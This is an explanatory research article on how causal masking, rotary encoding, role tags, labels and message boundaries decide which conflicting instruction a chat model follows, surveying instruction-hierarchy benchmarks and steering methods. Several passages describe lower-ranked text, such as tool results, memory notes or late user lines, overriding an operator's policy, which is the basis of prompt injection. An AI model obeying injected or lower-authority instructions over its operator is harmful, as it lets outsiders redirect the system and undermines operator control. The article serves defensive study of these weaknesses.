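# How transformer position mechanisms shape which instructions a model treats as authoritative

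## Position, roles and instruction priority in a chat model

A chat model is a language model trained to hold conversations. Like any language model, it writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it. Its input is a single sequence that combines standing rules from the application's operator, requests from the user, and output from programs the model has called, such as a web search. When two of these sources give incompatible instructions, the reply can follow only one of them.

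When instructions conflict, developers want the model to rank them by source, usually placing system or developer rules above user requests and user requests above tool outputs. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. But nearly all chat models are transformers, which have mechanisms for representing each token's position, and these mechanisms may favour an instruction merely because of where it appears. Here, an "authoritative" instruction means one the model follows in a conflict, whether or not it should.

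A system message, which carries the operator's rules, might read "Answer in English," while the user then writes "Answer in French." *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) tested a version of this conflict on Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google. The model obeyed the system message in 61.7% of cases when one harmless exchange separated the two instructions, and in none when eight did. The instructions and their roles stayed the same. But the extra exchanges added text as well as distance between the instructions, so the result alone cannot show that distance was responsible.

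### From messages to tokens

Applications store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a field that names its role. A chat template then flattens the list into one stream and marks the boundaries with role tags, special tokens that identify a message as system, user, assistant or tool. The tags differ between model families, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents. Qwen models use a start marker, the name of the role, a line break, the text and an end marker. Counting every word, full stop, line break and marker as one token (real tokenisers differ in detail), the example becomes a stream of 19 tokens:

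| Position ID | Tokens | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | start marker, "system", line break | role tag |
| 3–6 | "Answer", "in", "English", full stop | system instruction |
| 7 | end marker | role tag |
| 8–10 | start marker, "user", line break | role tag |
| 11–14 | "Answer", "in", "French", full stop | user instruction |
| 15 | end marker | role tag |
| 16–18 | start marker, "assistant", line break | opening of the reply |

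The left column lists the position IDs. The model predicts the first word of its reply at token 18, 13 places after "English" and 5 after "French".

The tags in tokens 8 to 10 identify the author of the word "French", which is token 13 and has no author label of its own. The model has to either move that information to token 13 by computation or infer the author from something other than the tags.

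### Attention, layers and the causal mask

Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the token's vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. By the middle of the stack, the vector at "French" can hold more than the word's meaning, such as the fact that the word is part of a request about the language of the reply.

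Inside an attention block, learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. The query expresses what the token draws on, the key what it matches, and the value what it passes along. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, sets out the standard formulas. For token m attending to token n, with vectors of length d:

score: sₘₙ = qₘ · kₙ / √d

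weight: αₘₙ = exp(sₘₙ) / Σⱼ exp(sₘⱼ), with j running from 0 to m

output at token m: Σⱼ αₘⱼ vⱼ

The middle step is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose that at token 18 only "English" and "French" have scores worth counting, 2 and 3. Their weights are then 0.27 and 0.73. Attention is therefore a fixed budget, and any method that raises the weight of one instruction takes weight from something else. (Often that something is an attention sink, a token that draws a large share whatever it means.)

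A block runs many such computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and the block joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by a further matrix. One head may track the previous word while another links a pronoun to a name. Information can also reach a token indirectly. "French" may take up information from "English" in an early layer, and token 18 may then receive the combined result from "French" in a later one. The weight that the last token places on an instruction is therefore an incomplete measure of how much the instruction matters.

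The sum in the softmax stops at m because of the causal mask, the rule that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In practice, the mask adds minus infinity to the score of every later token, which makes its weight zero. In the example, the user's tokens can attend to the system message, but not the other way round. The vectors at tokens 3 to 6 are therefore the same whether the user asks for French, English or a poem, and no vector before token 13 can contain information about the conflict. The keys and values of processed tokens also never need recomputing, so the software stores them in a key-value cache and reuses them for all later tokens.

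### Rotary encoding

Apart from the mask, these formulas contain nothing about where a token stands. Most current models supply that information through rotary encoding (RoPE), which Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, call the de facto standard for large models. RoPE splits every query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle equal to the position ID times a fixed speed. The speed of pair i is

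θᵢ = 10,000^(−2i/d)

so that for vectors of length 128 the speeds run from 1 radian per token in the fastest pair to about 0.0001 in the slowest. When a query meets a key at distance p, the two rotations partly cancel and only their difference remains. The pair then contributes

|qᵢ| |kᵢ| cos(φᵢ + pθᵢ)

to the dot product, where φᵢ is the angle between the two arrows before any rotation. The table gives the cosine for arrows that start out aligned (φᵢ = 0):

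| Distance p | 1 radian per token | 0.0001 radian per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.000 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.000 |
| 5 (token 18 to "French") | 0.28 | 1.000 |
| 13 (token 18 to "English") | 0.91 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.995 |

A fast pair is sensitive to small changes in distance. Moving a word by two places can turn its contribution from positive to strongly negative. But the pair completes a circle every 6.3 tokens, so distances of 1 and 1,000 give nearly the same value. A slow pair hardly changes over a thousand tokens, so its contribution depends mostly on the content of the words. The rotation does not inherently favour nearer text. In this toy case, the fast pair gives the more distant "English" the larger value. How a model uses distance depends on the queries and keys it has learned.

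Attention heads differ widely in how they use position. Jonasson found that in Phi-1, a small Microsoft model, many heads have an initial angle of about 1 radian in the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions, which makes the score peak at the immediately preceding token. In Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues measured one head that effectively attended to one or two tokens regardless of input length, and another that attended to several hundred, with the number growing as the input got longer. Some models, including Phi-1, rotate only part of each query and key, so the rotation adds no position information to the rest.

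Since only the differences between position IDs matter, adding 100 to every ID changes no attention score. Adding 100 only to the IDs from token 8 onward can change the scores, even though the prompt's text stays the same, because the distance from token 18 to "English" grows from 13 to 113 while the distance to "French" stays at 5.

### What "position" can mean

That last manipulation works because "position" covers several things that ordinarily change together. One is the order of the text. Putting the user's sentence before the system's reverses which instruction's tokens can attend to the other's, and it also changes the position IDs. Some templates do not allow this order. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) notes that Qwen 3.5's template rejects any system message that does not come first. Another is the position ID, which a researcher can change without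 moving the text.

The mask separately controls which tokens each token can attend to. A researcher could block tokens 11 to 14 from attending to the system message and let token 18 attend to both instructions, without changing any IDs. The mask also carries some positional information even without rotary encoding, because the first "Answer" has three tokens before it and the second has eleven.

Finally, position can mean a token's place relative to a message boundary. Two sentences can appear in the same order within one user message or across two consecutive user messages. Their roles and wording are the same in both cases, and the distance between them differs by only a few tokens, but in the second case an end marker and a start marker separate them. A study that reports an "effect of position" may have changed any of these four things, and usually more than one.

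### What else can lend an instruction weight

A system prompt comes first, arrives in the system role, and tends to read like a policy. If the model obeys it, any of these features could be the reason. The role tag is the only one that a well-built application prevents others from setting. Anyone can type a label, which is ordinary text that states where an instruction comes from, such as "Operator policy: answer in English". Writing style is less definite than a label and includes the confident, impersonal phrasing of a rulebook.

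Labels can have large effects without any change of role. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.5 adopted a supplied assertion 96.2% of the time under the label "Instruction:" and 11.6% under "Example:". Those trials measured whether the model adopted an assertion, which is simpler than choosing between two commands. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that a model internally represents text written in the style of its own reasoning as reasoning, even when the text appears between user tags. Laddha and colleagues kept each instruction's wording fixed and found that its order affected how often the model followed it over a competing instruction. For a labelled operator policy, it also mattered whether the policy appeared in the system (or developer) message or in a user message.

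### Where the ranking comes from

Wallace and colleagues proposed the ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine, because a stranger's text had the same power as the operator's. Operating systems solved this problem with levels of privilege, and the paper proposed the same for instructions, with the model deferring to the more privileged instruction when two conflict. The researchers used three levels and trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of conflict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this work as the first training-based response to the problem.

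OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which describes how its models should behave, sets out five levels of authority: root (rules that nobody can override), system, developer, user and guideline. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless an instruction with authority grants it. The model should follow every applicable instruction except where it conflicts with "a higher-authority instruction or a later instruction at the same authority". System messages come from OpenAI itself, so an operator's rule about English would arrive as a developer message, which would still outrank the user's messages.

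OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Under a new rule, preferences that the model infers from past conversations never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). The document describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

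The order of conflicting instructions should decide which one a model follows only when they have the same rank. If a user asks for English and then, two messages later, for French, the model should answer in French. If the operator asks for English and the user for French, it should answer in English. A model that always follows the latest instruction gets the first case right and the second wrong, so a preference for recent text is a defect only where it overrides a difference in rank. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses order only to break ties. It attaches a numbered privilege to each instruction and lets instructions of any rank appear anywhere in the prompt.

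The source of a text does not fully determine how a model should treat it either. Kariyappa and Suh describe an email that asks when a company will release its next model. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the email is only text to summarize. If the user wants the emails answered, the same question implies a task, which may conflict with a system rule against sharing project details. A model can therefore reply wrongly because it missed an instruction, ranked two instructions wrongly, or reasoned its way to the right decision but failed to carry it out.

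### Probes and steering

Behaviour alone rarely separates these possibilities, so researchers also look inside the model. They run it on many texts, record the residual stream at some layer, and train a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict a property of each token, such as whether it is in a system or a user message. If the probe works on new texts, the property is readable at that layer. But the probe may be relying on something else that goes along with the property. In ordinary conversations system text comes first and sounds like policy, so a probe for "system" may really detect early tokens or formal prose. Ye and colleagues controlled for wording by wrapping identical passages of web text in each of five role tags, so that only the tags differed. Even with such controls, a probe can detect information that has no influence on what the model does. Similarly, when Kariyappa and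 Suh asked Gemma directly whether the language instructions conflicted, it answered with near-perfect accuracy, even at lengths where it never obeyed the system message.

Steering tests whether an internal quantity influences a model's output by changing that quantity while the model runs, without changing the trained weights. The most common form adds a vector to the residual stream, h′ = h + c·v, where c sets the strength. To obtain v, one can average the residual stream over runs in which the model obeyed the system message, then subtract the average over runs in which it obeyed the user. Other forms raise the attention weights on a continuous run of tokens, such as the words of one instruction, or edit the values in the key-value cache. None of these requires moving any text, so steering suits systems whose prompt order is fixed. But if the system message asks for English, the user asks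 for French, and adding v switches the reply from French to English, the vector may have given the system message more authority or simply made the model write English.

### Five tests for an internal intervention

The following tests distinguish between such explanations and apply to every method said to have found or changed instruction priority inside a model.

1. Is priority readable beyond surface features? A probe that predicts the winner should do better than a guess from position, role tag, label, length and topic. Otherwise it may have recovered facts about the prompt, which anyone could read off the text, and nothing about how the model ranks instructions.

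2. Does changing the signal change behaviour? A direction in the residual stream may separate obedient from disobedient runs perfectly and still be a by-product. Adding it, removing it or replacing it with its counterpart from another run has to alter which instruction the model follows, and a random change of equal size should not do as well.

3. Does the change favour the entitled source, that is, the one that the hierarchy ranks higher? Swapping the contents gives a direct check. With "Answer in French" in the system message and "Answer in English" from the user, an intervention on priority should now produce French. One that still produces English has found a language preference. The same precaution applies to any pair of instructions of which the model finds one easier or more habitual.

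4. Does the effect survive a changed layout? Layout means the order of the instructions and their division into messages. An intervention fitted on prompts with the system message first and the user's message directly after it may have latched on to token positions. It should also work with several exchanges in between, with both instructions inside one message, and, where the template permits, with the operator's rule last.

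5. What does it cost in other abilities? Strong steering can garble a model's prose or lower its accuracy on unrelated tasks. There is also a cheap way to win every conflict, which is to ignore users altogether. The model therefore needs testing on conversations without any conflict, where a user who asks for French should get French.

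## Which instruction wins when order, role and label are varied separately

In October 2026 Laddha and colleagues tried to separate the effects of an instruction's position, role and label. They sent the same sentences in different orders, roles and messages, and recorded which instruction each model followed. They found no earlier study that varied all three while keeping the text the same.

### A prompt with five sources

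The WhoWins benchmark contains 1,080 scenarios. Each combines a task with up to five instructions that cannot all be followed in one reply. The instructions might name different tools to call first, places to write a file, output formats, or orders for the same three steps. A smaller group of scenarios has two instructions, one to carry out an action and the other to refuse. A program checks the model's tool calls or text to determine which instruction it followed, so the scores do not depend on another language model's judgement.

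The table shows one trial, with its parts in the order the model received them. The model had to write the data a web service returns about an account, and each source required a different style for the field names.

| Source | Message | Label | Style demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | system | "Operator policy for this deployment." | camelCase |
| Repository configuration | same system message | "Repository configuration for this workspace." | PascalCase |
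| User | user | none | kebab-case |
| Tool result | tool | "Returned by the config_read tool." | SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE |
| (the task itself) | user | "Task:" | none |
| Saved memory note | user | "Your saved note from an earlier session." | snake_case |

Under the instruction hierarchy, the operator's instruction should win, so the names should be in camelCase. Qwen3-8B instead used the style from the tool result, which ranks lowest. The tool's line was neither first nor last in the prompt, but the model called the configuration tool a second time before answering, and the tool returned the same line, making it the most recent text. We can't tell from one trial whether the model followed the line because it came from the tool or because it was the most recent.

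The researchers therefore ran thousands of trials on each of 14 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download): five from the Qwen 3 family, seven from Qwen 3.5, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They ran each Qwen model with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The gpt-oss models always reason. The resulting 26 configurations produced 1,887,356 scored replies.

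A reply counts as decided when it follows an instruction that exactly one source gave. Percentages below are shares of decided replies unless otherwise noted, and ranges run from the lowest configuration to the highest.

### One message or two

The Boundary experiment sets a line from the user against a saved memory note in 270 scenarios. In one layout, both lines share the message that contains the task. In the other, each has its own user message ahead of the task. The wording and the role stay the same, and the researchers sent each layout in both orders. The table gives four of the configurations:

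| Model | First line wins, one message | First line wins, two messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 84.6% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking on | 85.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, thinking off | 90.1% | 56.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.1% | 53.2% |

In all 26 configurations, the first line won less often when the lines were split across two messages than when they were in the same message. Its share fell by 20 to 61 percentage points, from a range of 72 to 95% to a range of 23 to 63%. With two messages, the later line won in 16 configurations, while the first line kept a majority in the two smallest Qwen 3.5 models and in two of the larger ones with thinking off.

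Another experiment, the Ladder, found the same reversal with other sources. It tested five sources in every pair, every triple and all together. The operator policy and the repository configuration always shared the system message, in either order, and the second line won only 11 to 36% of the time. The user, tool and memory lines each had their own message, and the later line won 69 to 89% of conflicts among them on Qwen 3, 60 to 81% on Qwen 3.5 and 51 to 58% on gpt-oss.

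These results rule out the idea that an instruction's influence depends only on how many tokens separate it from the reply. The first line is farther from the reply in both layouts, and splitting the message adds only a few tokens of role tags between the two lines, so a rule that favoured near or far text would give the same winner in both. The fast pairs in rotary encoding could respond to a shift of a few tokens, but the instructions vary in length across the 270 scenarios, so such effects should largely cancel.

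The message boundary must therefore matter in some way, and a constant pull towards early or late text cannot explain the results. Perhaps models have learned from conversations that a new message updates earlier ones, whereas a list inside one message puts the main point first. Or perhaps they give more weight to a line that directly follows a role tag. The experiment does not distinguish these possibilities. Position mechanisms may well contribute to both, since a model needs them to work out which tag precedes which line.

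Under OpenAI's rule for instructions of equal authority, the later one wins, with no exception for two lines in one message. But all 26 configurations, including both OpenAI models, usually followed the earlier line when both were in the same message, so the instruction hierarchy doesn't explain these results either.

The position of the task also affects which instruction wins. In the Ladder, the task line appears at different points among the user, tool and memory lines. With thinking off, Qwen3-14B followed the later of two instructions 96% of the time when that instruction came after the task, but 75% when both came before it. Every Qwen 3 configuration showed this drop, which ranged from 17 to 29 percentage points. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a line after the task may read as a correction to it. On gpt-oss the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance.

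### The operator's line against later ones

In the Ladder, the operator's line always comes before the user, tool or memory line that it conflicts with. It won 6 to 17% of these conflicts on Qwen 3 and 12 to 42% on Qwen 3.5, compared with 63% on gpt-oss-20b and 76% on gpt-oss-120b. On Qwen 3, early lines generally do badly, but the operator's line did even worse than early lines from the user, a tool or memory, so the system role did not protect it.

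Roughly a fifth of the usable gpt-oss replies (those neither cut off nor faulty) contained no action, mostly because they were requests for missing content. Counting these replies as losses for the operator lowers its share to 51% on gpt-oss-120b and 35% on gpt-oss-20b. The larger model's figure is still higher than the roughly 30% for the similarly sized Qwen3.5-122B, but the smaller model's figure no longer stands out.

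To separate role from order, the Operator experiment sends the operator's line either in the real system message or as the same text in a user message, and either before or after the opposing line. (For gpt-oss, the "system message" is the developer message, where that format puts the operator's rules.) The table gives the operator's share of wins:

| Model | System message, first | User message, first | System message, last | User message, last |
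|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 9.9% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking on | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, thinking on | 42.3% | 47.1% | not possible | 60.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.9% | 67.9% | 87.6% | 54.2% |

On Qwen3-8B, the policy won almost four times as often when it came from the user's side of the conversation. On gpt-oss-120b, moving the policy to the end raised its share by about 13 points in the developer message but lowered it by about 14 in a user message, so the effects of order and role on this model can't be treated as independent.

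A late system message helped on every model that accepts one, adding 20 to 48 points on Qwen 3 and 12 to 20 on gpt-oss. On Qwen 3, that was enough for a majority in only 3 of 10 configurations. Laddha and colleagues point out that sending the policy last is also a doubtful defence, because a model that favours late text will favour an attacker's late text too.

When the task was to call a tool or write a file, an operator instruction sent first did worse in the real system message than as labelled text in a user message. The gap was 6 to 49 points and appeared in all 26 configurations. The system role itself may not be the cause, because the two placements also differ in where the instruction sits relative to the tool descriptions. All three model families' chat formats put those descriptions in the system or developer turn, so the instruction in the system message sits beside them, while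 the labelled copy comes after them.

The other tasks help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. Format tasks give the model no tools for the task itself, and no configuration showed a clear drop on them, which fits the idea that tool descriptions get in the way. But tasks about step order and refusal do include tools, and on gpt-oss the real developer message gained 19 to 26 points there, so tool descriptions alone cannot explain the whole pattern, at least on that model.

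Thinking mode did not reliably restore the ranking. When the operator's line came first in the system message, thinking raised the operator's share at four of five Qwen 3 sizes, by up to 13 points, but lowered it at five of seven Qwen 3.5 sizes by a similar amount. Sampling settings also differed between the thinking and non-thinking modes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking.

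Despite the paper's title, none of these contrasts changes only the label. Each source has one fixed label or none, and in both roles the operator's line is labelled "Operator policy for this deployment." The Operator experiment therefore measures what the role adds to a labelled instruction. Evidence on the label's own effect has to come from other studies.

### The same conflicts in longer prompts

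Most of the instructions are single sentences, which real deployments rarely use. The Context experiment places them in longer text written for 50 tool and file-write scenarios. The operator's rule becomes one sentence in a system prompt of about 200 words, such as one for a research consultancy's assistant, and the opposing line appears in a user's request, a configuration file or a page of dated notes. The researchers tested each conflict with and without the surrounding text.

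With surrounding text added, the operator's line won less often where it had been strong. Its share of wins fell from 76% to 46% on gpt-oss-20b, from 85% to 70% on gpt-oss-120b, and from 47% to 15% on Qwen3.5-122B with thinking off. On Qwen 3, where the bare line won at most 20% of the time, the surrounding text raised its share in half of the configurations. In conflicts without the operator, the later line won a clear majority in 25 of 26 configurations.

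The embedded prompts are more realistic, but they are also longer, and they put the policy in the middle of its message instead of alone at the top. Because the first line in a message has such a strong advantage, losing that position may have weakened the operator's policy, although the opposing line lost it too. Either way, results from one-line prompts probably overstate how reliably gpt-oss follows an operator's policy over an opposing instruction in practice.

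### How far order predicts the winner

Laddha and colleagues also tested how well order predicts the outcome when three or five sources conflict. They fitted simple statistical models to the two-way conflicts only, and then had these forecast the larger ones. LS below is a forecast's average log probability for what actually happened:

share of gap recovered = (LS of the forecast − LS of a uniform guess) / (LS of the reference − LS of a uniform guess)

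The reference uses the observed frequencies for each set of sources in each order. A forecast based only on the rank order of the conflicting lines recovered 50 to 62% of the gap on Qwen 3, 5 to 50% on Qwen 3.5 and 1 to 27% on gpt-oss. Order therefore accounts for much of what can be predicted about Qwen 3, but very little for gpt-oss-20b. Adding the task line's position improved the forecast in every configuration. Adding a separate strength for each source improved it in both gpt-oss models and in 10 of 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, but in only 3 of 10 Qwen 3 configurations.

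There is also a mathematical limit to what two-way conflicts can reveal. Take two imaginary models that rank instructions A, B and C differently from one reply to the next:

| Ranking, best first | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% | 20% |
| B, A, C | 20% | 50% |
| C, B, A | 30% | 0% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 30% |

Both models follow A over B half the time, and both follow A over C and B over C 70% of the time, so no two-way test can distinguish them. When all three instructions are present, however, model 1 follows A in half of its replies and model 2 does so in a fifth. Most hierarchy benchmarks test only pairs of instructions, but an agent with tools and memory often receives instructions from more than two sources.

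User lines won 53 to 79% of their conflicts with tool results, depending on the configuration. But even when nothing opposed them, the models carried out a user's line more often than the same line from a tool, by up to 25 points. Part of the user's apparent authority therefore comes from models acting more readily on user messages in general, rather than from ranking them above tool results.

### Earlier benchmarks, and what they confounded

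Before this study, the main evidence came from benchmarks that kept each source in its usual place. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind the many-tier benchmark, contains 3,538 examples across nine tasks. In one task, the system message asks the model to extract the verbs from a text, but the user asks for a Spanish translation instead. Each task also has a version without conflict, which puts everything in a single user message to measure the model's basic ability.

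| Model | All in one message, no conflict | Conflict between sources |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 47.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 14.0 |

The absolute scores are out of date because they come from 2024 models, but the design problem remains. In these conflicts, the system message comes before the user's message, and the user's request comes before the tool output, so the instruction that should win is also the earlier one. A model that recognises roles but favours recent messages would fail in the same way as one that ignores roles.

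*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) controlled for content more tightly. It combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as "at least ten sentences" and "fewer than five", and put each constraint in the system message half the time. When given only one constraint, the six models tested satisfied it in 75 to 91% of cases. When the user's message contradicted the system message, they followed the system message's constraint in only 10 to 46% of cases on average. The figure was 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 41% for GPT-4o.

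The models also had strong preferences between the constraints themselves. The researchers measured these by placing both constraints in the user message, in both orders, and computing

bias = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the model followed each one. Values often exceeded 0.5 in size, which means the model followed one constraint more than three times as often as the other. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, for example. A system message that asks for lowercase will therefore look authoritative for reasons unrelated to its role.

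*Control Illusion* attributed constraints to people of different social standing and found that models followed these cues more reliably than they followed the system role. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), which reuses the prompts, describes a constraint from a CEO against one from an intern, and one endorsed by 90% of surveyed experts against a minority view. Both constraints appear in a single user message. *Control Illusion* suggests that models learn such rankings from pretraining text, and that these may outweigh later training on roles.

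Order could explain part of that gap. As Laddha and colleagues note, *Control Illusion* swapped the order of the socially framed constraints but always put the system message first. The CEO's constraint came first half the time and appeared in the same message as the constraint it conflicted with. The system's constraint was always in the earlier of two messages, and the earlier instruction tends to lose on many of the models Laddha and colleagues tested. Those were different and mostly newer models, so the size of this effect on the 2024 models is unknown. A fair comparison would test both kinds of authority in the same layout.

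*Control Illusion* also has some of the better evidence on labels. Adding a sentence that told the model which constraint to prioritise raised Llama 3.1 70B's obedience from 14% to 33–37%. When the researchers also named the constraints in the text ("Constraint 1: ..."), obedience rose to 76–80%. Whether the guidance appeared in the system or the user message made little difference. So ordinary text had far more effect than the role tag. But the text stated the ranking outright, and following a stated ranking is simpler than inferring one from the source of each instruction.

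Other studies, several of which Laddha and colleagues review, place everything in one message and look only at order. Purpura and colleagues (2026) found both primacy and recency effects in prompts with up to 20 constraints, and Yang and colleagues (2026) found that seven models favoured the earlier of two contradictory pieces of evidence. The preference for the first line therefore appears outside WhoWins, but not always in longer lists. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares a system–user conflict with a control that puts the same pair inside one user message, which removes the role difference and the message boundary at the same time.

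### Scores in 2026 and gains from training

Newer models do much better on simple conflicts. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) report average compliance of 84.6% when a user contradicts the system message and 69.6% when a tool output contradicts the user. Several models resisted unauthorised tool actions more reliably than injected instructions that changed the reply's language or facts. A single average can hide a serious weakness, because a model that does well when a user contradicts the system message may still do badly when the instruction arrives through a tool.

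Conflicts with many levels of rank are harder. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues has 853 tasks with up to 12 numbered levels. The best of ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 42.7%, and GPT-5.4 solved 39.5%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on some two-level tests. The scoring is strict because a reply must satisfy every winning instruction. On the coding tasks, which had about six winning style rules each, GPT-5.4 satisfied all the winning style rules 67.9% of the time. That would be roughly 94% per rule if its errors were independent.

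However, other results from this benchmark point to fragility. Switching from ranks (1, 2, 3) to arbitrary priority scores lowered the results of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the coding tasks by about 8 points each. In 16% of tasks, small changes to the priority scores that kept their order changed whether GPT-5.4 passed. GPT-5.4 improved from 15.5% without reasoning to 60.9% at high reasoning effort. The researchers do not report how an instruction's position affected its chance of winning. The models date from early 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

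In a similar test in WhoWins, a system rule gave lower priority numbers precedence, and Qwen3.5-122B with thinking on followed the rule in 95% of decided replies. In the Ladder, the same configuration followed the operator's line over a later one only 37% of the time. Evidently the model can apply a ranking that the prompt spells out, but it does not apply the one implied by the roles, either because it does not infer that ranking or because it gives it little weight.

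Training on conflicting instructions can raise scores substantially. *IH-Challenge* (Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers on practice tasks. According to Laddha and colleagues, training GPT-5-Mini on it raised the model's average over 16 robustness benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead treat the hierarchy as a reasoning problem and reward the model for resolving conflicts between system and user instructions that have checkable answers. Smaller efforts have done less well. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four types of conflict, and it improved only inconsistently on the two types they had left out.

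A model can score higher after training by learning to favour text near the start of the prompt, so higher scores do not show that it has stopped relying on order. The gpt-oss models are the most encouraging case. OpenAI trained them to rank system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages, and they favour the developer message even when it comes last. But there are only two of these models, and they differ from Qwen in chat format and serving software as well as in training. Nobody has published equivalent order-controlled tests of the leading closed models. Such tests would be hard for outside researchers to run, because hosted services add system prompts and input processing that users cannot see.

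## How causal masking and rotary encoding give early and late text more influence

The experiments above show that order affects which instruction a model follows, but not why. One possible cause is causal masking, which can produce the effect without any training. In a stack of causally masked layers, early tokens have more routes to the final token than late ones do. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned this observation into a theorem, which later theories extend or correct.

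### Why depth favours the first token

Wu and colleagues analyse a simplified transformer with one attention head per layer, no residual stream and no feed-forward blocks. In each layer, a token's new vector is a weighted average of the vectors it can attend to, multiplied by a value matrix. If A⁽ᵗ⁾ is the table of attention weights in layer t, the product

P = A⁽ᵗ⁾ ⋯ A⁽¹⁾ A⁽⁰⁾

gives the share Pᵢⱼ of token i's content that comes from input token j by all routes together. Numbering the tokens from 1, the theorem for the causal mask is that for every token i

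Pᵢ₁ → 1 as the number of layers grows, and

Pᵢⱼ ≤ C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ for every j > 1,

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The bound shrinks faster for later tokens.

The theorem assumes a fixed upper bound on the size of the query and key matrices in every layer, and on the products of the value matrices. Attention scores then stay within a fixed range, so the softmax gives every permitted token a weight of at least ε. The first token dominates because tracing a token's content backwards, one layer at a time, always leads to the same token or an earlier one. Token 1 can attend only to itself, so any trace that reaches it stays there, and the share of traces that end at token 1 grows with each layer.

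Three tokens are enough to show the effect. Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. Token 1 then gives itself a weight of 1, token 2 gives 1/2 to each of two tokens, and token 3 gives 1/3 to each of three. The table shows where token 3's content comes from:

| Layers | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
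| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |

Token 1's advantage in influencing token 3 comes entirely from indirect routes, since no layer gives token 1 extra weight when token 3 attends. Through three layers, six routes lead from token 1 to token 3, three lead from token 2, and only one leads from token 3 to itself. Lee and Clark (2026) point out in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* that the receiving token controls only its direct connection to a source. Token 18 can therefore put little weight on "English" and still receive its content through "French".

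The mask affects which tokens gain the most influence. With a sliding window, each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Content still converges on the first token, but more slowly because it takes several hops to get there. With a prefix mask, all later tokens can attend to the first K tokens, which can also attend to one another. Content then converges on the whole group, and each member keeps some share. A system prompt processed this way would gain influence as a whole. Under the ordinary causal mask, the limit favours only the first token, which in a chat prompt is usually a marker and not part of any instruction.

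The theorem also describes a limit that real models may not come near. A score 20 below the highest gets a softmax weight of at most about two in a billion. With ε that small, the bound rules out almost nothing at 60 or 80 layers.

### The opposing pull towards recent text

Positional encodings can work against the mask. The simplest case is a decay mask (the method known as ALiBi), which subtracts m from a score for every token of distance. Within one layer, weights then fall off roughly as e^(−mx) at distance x. Over many layers, Wu and colleagues show that the influence of a token at distance x is, up to constant factors,

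(number of routes) × e^(−mx), where the number of routes is the binomial coefficient "t + x choose x".

The first factor grows with distance and the second shrinks. Their product peaks at about

x* = t / (eᵐ − 1).

With t = 32 layers, a decay of m = 0.8 puts the peak 26 tokens back, and m = 0.1 puts it about 300 tokens back. More layers move the peak towards the start of the text, and stronger decay moves it towards the end. The result does not specify constant factors, so it predicts these directions more reliably than the peak's exact location.

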